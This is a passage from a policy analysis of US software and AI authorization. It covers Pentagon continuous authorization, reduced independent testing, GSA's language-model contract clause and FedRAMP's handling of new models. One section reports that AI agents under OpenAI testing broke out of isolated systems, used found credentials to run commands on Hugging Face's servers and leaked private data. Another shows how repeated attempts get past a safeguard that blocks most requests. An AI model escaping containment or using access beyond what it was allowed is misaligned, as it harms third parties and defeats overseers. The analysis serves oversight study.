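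Under an ordinary ATO, a major change to the software can require another review. With continuous authorization, an official instead approves the team, its development tools and the checks that run on every change. The team can then release updates that pass those checks without waiting for another approval. A 2022 Pentagon policy required the team to monitor its security controls continuously, be able to defend the system against attacks as they happen, and use an approved, secure development process. If the team stops meeting these conditions, the official can withdraw the approval.

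As with FedRAMP 20x, much depends on the quality of the automated checks, because a badly designed check will miss the same kind of flaw in every release.

In spring 2025, Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of the Pentagon's chief information officer, launched Software Fast Track for software that companies sell to the Pentagon. Under the plan, vendors would supply a list of their software's components and evidence from an outside assessor, which automated tools would help review. This could remove a lot of paperwork, but it would also leave much of the judgment to the assessor, so Fast Track needs the same safeguards against lenient assessors as FedRAMP.

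In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the Risk Management Framework, the process its officials had used for about a decade to reach an authorization to operate (ATO). The Pentagon criticized the old framework for its static checklists and manual work. The construct has five phases, from design to operation, and emphasizes automation, constant monitoring and reciprocity. The old framework also included monitoring, so the reform is partly a change of emphasis. The reform kept the official's signature, and a year later Pentagon rules still required both an ATO and a suitable FedRAMP authorization for software that companies deliver over the internet.

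### Rules for code that AI helps to write

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September, requires machine-readable evidence for all software on the department's networks, showing its components, how developers built it and how secure it is. ("Department of War" is the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department.) When one part of the department has produced this standard evidence, authorizing officials elsewhere in the department must accept it instead of repeating the assessment.

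The instruction also covers developers who use AI to write code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, drew attention to the rule that developers remain "fully accountable" for such code. The main requirements are:

- Teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and put it through the same or similar reviews and security tests as code that people write.
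- A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.
- Developers may put non-public code or documents only into approved AI tools on the department's own systems, and the contract for a tool must bar its supplier from using government data to train outside models.

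The approval rule will be hard to comply with if AI greatly increases the amount of code. Suppose a team makes 100 security-critical changes a month and each takes half an hour to review, or 50 hours in total. If AI tools raise the number to 500, review takes 250 hours, which is more than one full-time reviewer can manage. The team must then hire reviewers, slow down or read less carefully. The rule doesn't specify how thorough the human review must be, and a rushed reviewer could easily approve changes without understanding them.

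AI features in the software itself need measurable performance targets. The department must check that a feature meets them before deployment and keep checking afterwards. These checks are closer to what an AI approval scheme would need than FedRAMP's review of data protections is.

The instruction also requires software teams to plan for periodic, independent government cyber tests that confirm the findings of automated checks and look for other ways to attack the system. These tests are the most important safeguard in the document because a team that writes its own tests can't easily notice what it forgot to test.

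### Kessel Run and the harder programmes

The best-known early success was Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit in Boston. It grew out of a project to help staff at an air operations centre in Qatar, who were planning mid-air refuelling on a whiteboard. A small team built a working tool within months. A conventional project to modernize the software in the Air Force's operations centres was years late and well over budget. The Air Force cancelled it in 2017 and turned to Kessel Run's approach. In 2018 the unit received one of the first continuous authorizations.

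McQuade and colleagues cited Kessel Run as evidence that the Pentagon could produce "world-class software". However, the study's case stories came from members of its own team and their collaborators, according to a draft of the Defense Innovation Board's *Software Acquisition and Practices (SWAP) Study Vignettes* (2019). They are useful accounts of what insiders thought had worked, but not independent evaluations. A fast first release also doesn't show how secure the software was.

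The refuelling tool was probably the easiest part of the job because it served a small group of users with one clear problem. Replacing the rest of an operations centre's software took much longer because it meant connecting to many older systems. McQuade and colleagues acknowledged that the remaining challenge was to repeat such successes "at scale".

FORGE, the Space Force's large ground software programme for missile-warning satellites, began on a different fast route, the "middle tier", which is meant to produce a working prototype or a usable system within five years. In 2025 the programme told GAO that it had delivered its first usable version, was working on further releases, and had tested a fully digital prototype with copies of the real hardware and networks. FORGE had adopted modern methods and delivered something early, but it still needed more time than the middle tier allowed.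 By the following year its five years had run out and it had moved to the software pathway to develop and deliver operational capability.

### Modern methods without frequent delivery

Industry guidance recommends giving users working software as often as every two weeks. In June 2021, GAO found that only six of the 36 weapon programmes that reported using Agile delivered software in less than three months. In the next year's figures, 22 of 39 programmes using modern methods delivered software at least once a year, but only six did so every three months or faster, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD programs aren't delivering software frequently enough* (2022).

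According to FedScoop's *DOD still lags in delivering software for weapons systems*, Pentagon officials replied that six months to a year was a better target, given their safety and security requirements. Their argument is reasonable for software that controls a missile, where a mistake could kill people and each test may be slow and expensive, but it is much weaker for a scheduling tool. A programme can also show users new software every two weeks in a test environment while deploying it less often, so slower deployment does not justify waiting a year for feedback.

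GAO's later assessments give more detail on how programmes work. The table compares its 2025 report with GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes on the software pathway | 0 | 3 |
| Programmes using modern software methods on any route | 55 | 51 |
| Middle-tier programmes that did, or planned, the recommended cyber tests before moving to another route | 3 of 12 | 4 of 19 |
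| Major programmes doing cyber tests before key decisions | Fewer than the year before on three of four tests | Fewer than the year before |

Three programmes is a small number six years after the pathway began, and two of them, FORGE and a military GPS receiver, moved to it after using up their five years on the middle tier. The third, the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, uses the pathway for extra software alongside its main development. GAO covers only the costliest weapon programmes, so the pathway may be more widely used for smaller projects. The count may also miss some use within large programmes. For example, officials said they had moved all modernization of the F-22 fighter's software to the pathway in October 2025.

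The other 48 programmes that use modern methods follow routes that, unlike the pathway, do not require a user agreement. In 2025, GAO found that only nine of 22 programmes planning to develop in repeated steps had one. Without one, users may help write the requirements and then have little say until the software arrives years later, which is the problem Agile was meant to solve.

GAO also found some progress. In 2026, a larger share of programmes reported practices such as collecting user feedback, and fewer went without any of the recommended tools for tracking progress. But a programme can adopt these practices and still deliver software only once a year. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) looked at 24 of the Pentagon's business software programmes and found that the department had not reported required measures, such as customer satisfaction, for some of them.

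The 2026 instruction may make outside comparisons harder. It tells teams to measure how quickly and reliably they release software, but says these figures are not suitable for comparing teams. That limit is reasonable, because teams that expect to be ranked may split one update into five to look faster. Reports to the wider department will focus on outcomes that the owners of each mission or process define. To judge a team, however, an outsider also needs at least one measure that the team did not choose.

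The average time for major weapon programmes to deliver a first capability has risen to more than 12 years. An earlier GAO report found a rise from eight to 11 years. These figures mostly reflect engines, hulls and missiles, so they are weak evidence of whether the software reforms failed. But faster rules for software have not made the Pentagon's largest purchases faster overall.

### Security tests that come late

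The fall in early cyber tests is a more direct sign that checks may have weakened. Testing a weapon's software during development gives engineers time to fix the flaws they find. If testing happens after production starts, every weapon already built may need the repair, and officials will be under pressure to accept the flaw.

The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's radar, for example, plans two key cyber tests after production begins. GAO notes that this conflicts with the guidance in force at the time of its review. Programme officials generally defended early production as a reasonable balance of risks because other aircraft already use the radar. That argument makes sense for the radar hardware, but much less for software newly connected to a different aircraft.

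Several programmes told GAO they would test later than recommended, so a programme that missed an early test may still be tested. The Pentagon has since replaced the 2020 guidance that GAO used as its standard. Most of these programmes were not on the software pathway, so the pathway can't have caused the decline. Even so, the decline is a poor sign for reforms that promised to build security in from the start.

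### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports on programmes independently of the people who run them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require or that other offices already did. The table shows the civilian posts by area, from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

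| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorized posts. By either figure, the office had lost about half its posts or more by January 2026. Cyber assessment had nearly recovered, so the lasting losses were mainly elsewhere. Those losses could still weaken software checks, because modern weapons depend on software throughout and a cyber specialist may not know whether an aircraft's targeting software behaves correctly in flight.

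The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the average still rose from about three programmes per post to almost four. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, and feared that the armed services could use the middle tier to avoid some required tests. These are the views of people whose office had just lost much of its staff, but GAO independently concluded that the cuts limited how deeply and widely the office could oversee testing.

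CBS News reported that the office had also ended all its work with outside experts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre. GAO found that a stoppage on the support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, said that such experts are "people you can't just grab off the street" and that he expected the need for them to grow as AI and complex software spread.

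Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. There was also a case for changing how DOT&E worked. Its own *2025 Annual Report* called for new ways to test software-heavy systems, using data from a system's whole life. If developers and independent testers share a test flight, both get data without paying for a second one. But the independent testers still need enough people to draw their own conclusions from the data.

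### Better evidence or fewer checks?

Kessel Run's early speed seems to have come mostly from a better method. Its team built something small, showed it to users and automated the checks on later changes. There is no good evidence that the reforms have led to frequent delivery in large weapon programmes. Meanwhile, early cyber tests became rarer and independent testing lost staff.

Continuous authorization did not cause those losses. Hegseth ordered the staff cuts separately, as part of a wider effort to field weapons faster. In November 2025 he said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. This can be a sensible trade in wartime, when an imperfect drone today may save more lives than a perfect one in five years. But officials can judge the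 trade only if someone finds out how flawed the drone is, and the remaining testers warned about undocumented flaws.

The staff who have to read automated evidence are also in short supply. Of the 48 programmes GAO asked about staffing in 2026, 37 had lost staff. One had lost 38% of its core personnel in a year and replaced only a third of them. Automation may let fewer people check more releases, but a person still has to decide whether an unusual result matters.

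Continuous authorization is the most useful of these reforms for AI that changes often. If a developer updated its model every month and each update needed a two-month review, agencies would always use a model at least two months old. Such delays would encourage developers to make a separate government version, as under FedRAMP. With continuous authorization, an official would instead approve the developer's process, and each update could go live after passing agreed tests. Independent testers could examine some updates in depth, say three of the year's 12, without announcing which.

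Approving the process could also help private customers if the developer uses the same process for every model it sells. The developer is less likely to do so if the approved process runs on a platform the Pentagon owns, as many of the tools Pentagon software teams use do.

Such a scheme would also need to limit what the standing approval covers. Correcting a spelling mistake in a chatbot's menu should not require a new review, but a newly trained model might behave differently in situations that the agreed tests do not cover. The official could require a fresh independent test whenever the developer trains a new model or gives an existing one access to new tools, and allow smaller changes based on automated evidence. The government would need enough testers for the larger changes to prevent delays from returning.

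## What must companies do now to sell AI to the US government?

No single federal approval covers both an AI model's security and its behaviour. As of December 2026, a company that wants to sell a chatbot to agencies has to comply with FedRAMP's requirements for cloud services, a new contract clause for large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and any terms the buying agency adds under White House policy. The government also tests advanced models before release, but developers take part voluntarily.

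### FedRAMP's priority route for chatbots

On 12 August 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, made up of agencies' technology chiefs, urgently asked FedRAMP to give priority to conversational AI for everyday use by federal workers, according to GSA. FedRAMP opened a priority route six days later. To qualify, a service has to meet all of the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published:

- It offers features that large organizations expect, including single sign-on, automated account management, access based on a person's role, and real-time usage figures.
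- It keeps customers' data separate. Anything a model learns from a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five of the 24 largest agencies want it, or the council recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts for commercial products.
- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

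These criteria cover access control, data separation, demand and readiness. Like FedRAMP's ordinary review, they do not assess the model's capabilities, including any dangerous ones. That fits FedRAMP's job, which is to protect federal information, and the route only decides which services FedRAMP handles first. But agency officials have misread FedRAMP approvals before, and some may take priority treatment as a sign that a model is safe.

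The demand criterion also favours developers that agencies already know. FedRAMP's list of prioritized services named only OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. GSA acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects, so prioritization also disadvantaged other vendors. Being prioritized is less of an advantage now that ordinary applicants for Class B and C no longer need an agency sponsor.

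### The contract clause for language models

The most detailed AI rule sellers now face is GSA's clause on protecting government data in large language models, clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation. GSA announced the final version on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that contracting officers can use without waiting for formal rulemaking and may also add to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal rule. It could therefore disappear as quickly as the software attestation did, so companies have a reason not to rebuild their products around it.

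GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It does not apply when a contractor uses AI only on its own internal systems. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in a 6 November update.

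The clause protects prompts, documents and answers. It also protects what the law calls "government usage context", meaning records generated by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or what it may be planning. For example, a thousand questions about the same foreign port in a week might reveal a planned operation, even if one question would reveal little. Hosting and support firms may access government data only as far as the contract work requires.

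When the contract ends, the company must permanently delete the data and document the deletion. Law Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that this includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". Including the weights matters because a model can retain information from the documents used to fine-tune it, even after the company deletes those documents.

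### Who has to comply, and what they must report

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, written about an earlier draft of the clause, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool relies on another company's model, which the seller uses under standard online terms it can't negotiate.

Under the final clause, a model provider that handles the department's documents counts as a subcontractor, so the seller must pass the clause's duties down to it. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, but a provider that never agreed to it can refuse to accept those duties. A small seller would then have to find another provider or give up the sale. A large AI developer has far less to lose from refusing than a small seller that depends on its model.

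The seller must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and it shows compliance through its contracts with them, their attestations and records of its own checks. No outside assessor confirms any of this, so much of the clause relies on self-attestation, which worked badly when the Pentagon used it for its suppliers' cybersecurity.

The company must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of discovering it. For example, it would have to report that its provider was keeping veterans' letters it should have deleted. Because the duty covers only violations of the clause, the company might have nothing to report if a thief copied the model's weights without touching government data, although that theft could be far more dangerous to the public.

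The clause treats open models differently depending on what their developers publish. A "fully open" model comes with its architecture, weights, code and training data, while an "open-weight" model comes with its weights but not the corresponding training code and data. Contractors don't have to pass requirements about foreign ownership or control down to the suppliers of fully open models or other open-source components, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. The distinction makes some sense because training data can help an inspector look for deliberate tampering, but few developers publish enough for their models to count as fully open.

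The rule is less clear when the seller downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The model's developer never handles government data, so it isn't a subcontractor and the seller has nobody to pass the requirement to. The same gap can exist with a closed model if a cloud company hosts it and the developer never sees the data. The clause may then not bind the developer, even though only the developer can change how it trains the model.

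### Changes to the model and the right to test it

The contractor must report within seven calendar days any material change that makes the model's answers worse, more biased or less truthful, or that weakens its safety guardrails. Law Zava notes that this period starts when the contractor identifies the change. If a developer weakens a guardrail on 1 March and the contractor notices on 20 March, the notice is due on 27 March, by which time federal workers may have used the weaker version for 26 days.

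Agencies get more warning when a company replaces a model entirely. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. If another company controls when the old model is retired, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement.

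For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the contractor must supply a summary of the steps taken and the sources consulted, where the system records them. An official could use this to find out which file an agent opened before it gave a wrong answer. The clause acknowledges that such a record does not faithfully explain the model's internal reasoning.

The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can test the system as its employees use it, which is better than testing a demonstration version that may have different settings or safeguards. This part of the clause comes closest to independent AI assurance. But an agency doesn't have to run any tests, and the clause sets no passing score. Many agencies already lack the staff to review a FedRAMP package thoroughly, so they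 may rarely use this right without help from a central testing body.

Private buyers could copy some of these terms. Law Zava recommends that companies renewing AI contracts ask for the same trial period and the right to run their own tests. Section 508 may have spread accessible software this way. However, one consultant's advice only suggests how the clause could spread, and a small customer has less bargaining power than GSA.

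### How the clause changed

GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), followed by another in March and a revised proposal on 17 June. The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out shortly after the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. It would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred refusals based on the vendor's own policies. A developer whose policy forbade some kinds of surveillance could not have enforced that policy against an agency acting within the law.

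Purchasing conditions can therefore weaken a developer's safety practices as well as strengthen them. GSA dropped the broad licence from the June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That draft also protected trade secrets and required the government to give contractors written notice and time to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause.

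Several law firms tracked the other changes. For March, the table draws on Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). For June, it draws on Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) and on *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

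| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the contractor reports within 72 hours | Security incidents, followed by daily updates | Any known failure to follow the clause | Material violations of the clause |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for its service providers | Duties depend on four defined roles | Duties apply to suppliers that handle government data |
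| Political bias | "Unbiased AI principles", with termination for breaking them | Principles kept, in revised wording | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |

The 72-hour rule changed the most in substance. The June wording could have required a report about one log file deleted a day late. The final wording avoids that, but it leaves the contractor to judge what is "material". Unlike the March draft, it does not focus on security incidents.

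GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir were particularly worried about third-party models. Nvidia objected that publishers of open models would face duties they couldn't meet, because they might never see government data. Palantir objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, also argued that contractors can be responsible only for what they control.

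GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument that "obligations should follow the data". That principle is sensible for protecting data, because a publisher that never receives a document can't leak it, but it is a poor one for model safety, because the company that trained the model is usually best placed to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

Not every change favoured sellers. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor fixed its performance, whereas the final clause allows suspension at any time. The final version also expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. The protection for usage context closely resembles a test that procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman proposed at a GSA listening session in July.

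### The retreat from "unbiased AI principles"

The bias provisions came from an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order required agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means that a model should be accurate and objective and should acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

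GSA removed most references to the principles from the final clause, along with the ban on embedding ideological judgments. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Tillipman welcomed the changes and said they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and in a contract.

The retreat is only partial, because the duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy closely follows the order's first principle, and the contractor must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Her objection is strong because an agency can check whether a model gives the right date for a treaty, but it can't test for ideological content until someone decides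 which views count as ideological.

A vendor that breaks the terms could also have to pay for removing its model. The executive order told agencies to charge vendors these decommissioning costs when they end a contract for non-compliance. GSA's clause caps the charge at 25% of the value of the affected order when the government ends the contract for cause.

### What White House policy asks of agencies

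GSA can't remove the bias requirement altogether because the executive order still binds agencies. OMB told agencies in its December 2025 memo M-26-04 to put the two principles into their contracts for language models. At a minimum, they must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its limits, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. A vendor may therefore find stronger bias terms in one agency's contract, such as the Department of Energy's, than in GSA's clause.

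Two OMB memos from April 2025 cover other parts of buying and using AI. One of them, M-25-22, tells agencies to bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. It also tells them to avoid depending on one vendor and to favour American AI. GSA's March draft took its definition of American AI from this memo.

M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and sets stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. These rules apply to the document tool if it effectively decides who gets benefits, but probably not if it only sorts veterans' letters by subject.

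A general-purpose model may be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, and this approach handles that better than FedRAMP does. But the agency that wants the system also judges whether it is good enough, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The tests also cover only that agency's use, so they may reveal little about dangers elsewhere, such as whether criminals could use the same model to break into computers.

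### Voluntary tests of advanced models

Two other arrangements address those wider dangers, but neither is a condition of sale. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the body now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that the company fixed them within one business day. The flaws were in the standard product, so the fixes benefited every customer.

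Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before wider release. It provides for classified benchmarking and a role for trusted partners. Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, but also prevents outside researchers from judging the quality of the tests. According to Will's article on industry comments, White House officials said in August that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though that could change.

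A developer can decline these tests and still sell to agencies. FedRAMP doesn't ask for the results, and GSA's clause doesn't require the company to supply them. The government's most relevant tests of dangerous capabilities are therefore not tied to its power to refuse a purchase. Developers may cooperate more openly because they can't lose a contract over a bad result, but those with something to hide have the most reason to decline the tests.

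### Section 1513 and developer security

Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 comes closest to requiring security from AI developers themselves. It directs the Pentagon to create a framework of cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. The framework must address risks from insiders, compromised supply chains, tampering and theft, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. Congress asked for an update by 16 June 2026.

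Section 1513 places duties on the Pentagon, so a supplier has to comply only once the Pentagon puts the requirements into its purchasing rules or contracts. Private customers will benefit only if the requirements cover the developer's main systems, not just a separate environment for defence work.

Verifying AI developers' security is another problem. Congress told the Pentagon to build on existing schemes such as CMMC where feasible, but the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments in July 2026. Unless it restores them or finds other assessors, it may have to accept the developers' own word, as it now does for most other suppliers.

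Developer security is the largest gap in the current rules. None of them requires an outsider to check how well a developer protects the weights of all its advanced models.

| Rule or scheme | Data security | Model behaviour | Developer security | Incident reporting | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP certification | Yes | No | Only for the certified service | Yes, for the certified service | An assessor the vendor hires; FedRAMP and agencies review the evidence |
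| GSA clause | Yes | Accuracy, and notice of weaker guardrails | No company-wide requirement | Material violations, within 72 hours | Mostly the contractor; the government may test the model |
| OMB memos | Limits on training with government data | Bias terms, and tests for high-impact uses | No company-wide requirement | No general 72-hour duty | The agency that buys or uses the system |
| CAISI agreements and Executive Order 14409 | Not a condition of sale | Voluntary testing | Not a condition of sale | Not a condition of sale | Government testers, if the developer takes part |
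| Section 1513 | Planned | Protection against tampering planned | Planned | Depends on the framework | Depends on how the Pentagon applies it |

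## Can an AI model be authorized the way a cloud service is?

FedRAMP has approved AI products such as ChatGPT. These approvals cover the cloud service that runs the model and stores agencies' data. But a developer can change how the product behaves by installing a new model, without changing the servers, accounts or encryption. OpenAI did this in July 2026, a day after it released GPT-5.6 to the public.

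### How GPT-5.6 reached federal agencies

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that FedRAMP had granted Moderate authorization to ChatGPT Enterprise and the OpenAI API Platform, which lets other software send requests to the company's models. The announcement described the evidence as security indicators, automated checks and ongoing visibility into how the company runs the service, but did not mention any test of how the models behave.

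GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July in three versions, of which Sol is the most powerful. Federal customers got all three the next day under the existing approval, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. In late July, several of them became available to all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services.

In the same weeks, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got onto the internet from the isolated computers meant to contain them. On 10 July, the day agencies got GPT-5.6, one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. By the next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its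 part in the attack on 21 July.

An unreleased research model did most of this, but Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products do, so the incident doesn't show that a federal employee's chatbot would attack anyone. But an official deciding whether to connect Sol to an agency's systems would want to know about it.

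FedRAMP could not have tested GPT-5.6 when it approved the service, because the approval came months before the model's release. Its new rules for changes to approved services, which companies could adopt from 4 July, don't require a test before a model is installed. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) classes adding a model to an approved AI service as an "adaptive" change, as long as federal data doesn't go to new services. The company must notify agencies within ten business days after finishing the change. If OpenAI classed GPT-5.6 this way, the notice was due by 24 July, two weeks after agencies got the model and three days after OpenAI told the public about the attack.

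A "transformative" change requires at least 30 business days' notice before the company starts making it. New AI features count as transformative if they affect federal data differently, for example by training on it. Because the rule classifies changes mainly by their effect on that data, a switch to a far more capable model can count as a minor, "adaptive" change. Sol has an "ultra" mode that can delegate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If OpenAI offered that mode to agencies within the same service, it would probably count as adaptive too.

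The government examined GPT-5.6 separately from FedRAMP, so an agency could adopt the model without seeing the results. OpenAI staggered the release at the government's request, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes the model as the first advanced American one cleared for release through a government access process.

The light rule on changes removes what FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls one of the largest incentives to build separate government versions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* now lists every "flagship" GPT model in the company's commercial API as available to government customers. A long review of each new model could lead companies to build separate versions again.

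### What each part of FedRAMP becomes for a model

The first difficulty is deciding what falls inside the system boundary. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) includes everything likely to handle federal data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For ChatGPT, that clearly covers the servers that run the model, but whether it covers the computers used to train the model is less clear. Someone who tampered with the training data could teach a model to leak documents, but a company could argue that this isn't "likely". The OpenAI research systems that the agents broke into in July were probably outside the boundary, since OpenAI says customer data was unaffected.

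A boundary around federal data also misses harm to people who don't use the service. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reported another disclosure that September. A developer's agents could target an agency that has bought nothing from the developer, and no assessment of the government's version of ChatGPT would protect that agency.

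For a model, the boundary also has to include its tools and settings. The FedRAMP version of ChatGPT searches stored copies of web pages, which limits what it can do online. In August, Amazon began offering the two smaller GPT-5.6 models in its government cloud, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A customer there could connect them to tools that ChatGPT lacks, so reassuring test results for a model in one service may not apply to the same model in another.

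Fixed controls are harder to write for a model's behaviour than for security. A former employee's account is either open or closed, but a model refuses dangerous requests only some percentage of the time. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A useful control would need both a minimum blocking rate and a limit on repeated attempts, such as suspending the account after five. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* says the programme mostly does not set specific numbers, so FedRAMP would have to change its approach to write such a control.

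The assessor's job would change even more. In the second 20x pilot, assessors were there to "analyze and validate the information presented" by the company, according to FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*. Newer FedRAMP guidance also tells them to test the company's explanations through their own research. Most of the useful evidence about a model doesn't exist until someone devises attacks, runs thousands of trials and judges the answers. Few cloud assessors have those skills, and the developer would still choose and pay its assessor.

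Monitoring a cloud service relies heavily on scans for known flaws, and FedRAMP is moving from monthly submissions to reports every three months. Scanners have no equivalent list of flaws for an AI model, so monitoring one requires reviewing what people ask it and what it does. But GSA's contract clause restricts the vendor's access to those records, so the agency would have to do the monitoring itself or run an automated monitor inside the government's environment. The monitoring would also have to be fast. In July, eight days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's alarm, and a quarterly report could have come months later.

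### From benchmark scores to the vendor's own description

FedRAMP's draft framework for prioritizing new technology, published in early 2024, would have measured how well AI services performed on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. According to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), the final version replaced the benchmarks with model cards after more than 200 comments. A model card is the developer's description of a model's intended uses and limits.

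Even the benchmarks would only have helped decide which services FedRAMP reviewed first. Up to twelve services could get priority, and each still had to complete the normal security authorization. According to the FedRAMP draft, priority shortened only the wait before the review.

Dropping the benchmarks was defensible because developers can train a model to do well on a published test, and a score on general questions may be a poor guide to how well the model drafts replies to veterans. But a benchmark at least gives the buyer a result that someone else can reproduce, while a model card lets the vendor decide which weaknesses to mention.

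*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what vendors write when public buyers ask them to describe their own AI. It examines the AI FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, the group of state and local buyers. The form has 23 open-ended questions about matters such as training data, performance and evaluation. The researchers reviewed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

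Governments wanted to use the forms to check products and judge risks, while vendors often treated them as marketing or a low-risk formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design, evaluation and governance that buyers need. Vendors held back because they feared legal trouble and competitors, were unsure how readers would interpret their answers, and gained little from saying more. The coalition's own review mainly checked that the forms were complete. Kuehnert and colleagues concluded that the forms work poorly as assessments on their own but can start a useful conversation between buyer and vendor.

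The interviewed vendors all had 200 or fewer staff, so the result may not apply to OpenAI or Google, which publish long documents about their models. Large developers have the resources to write more, but they have the same reasons as small vendors to leave out damaging details, and probably more to lose by including them.

### What a clean test proves

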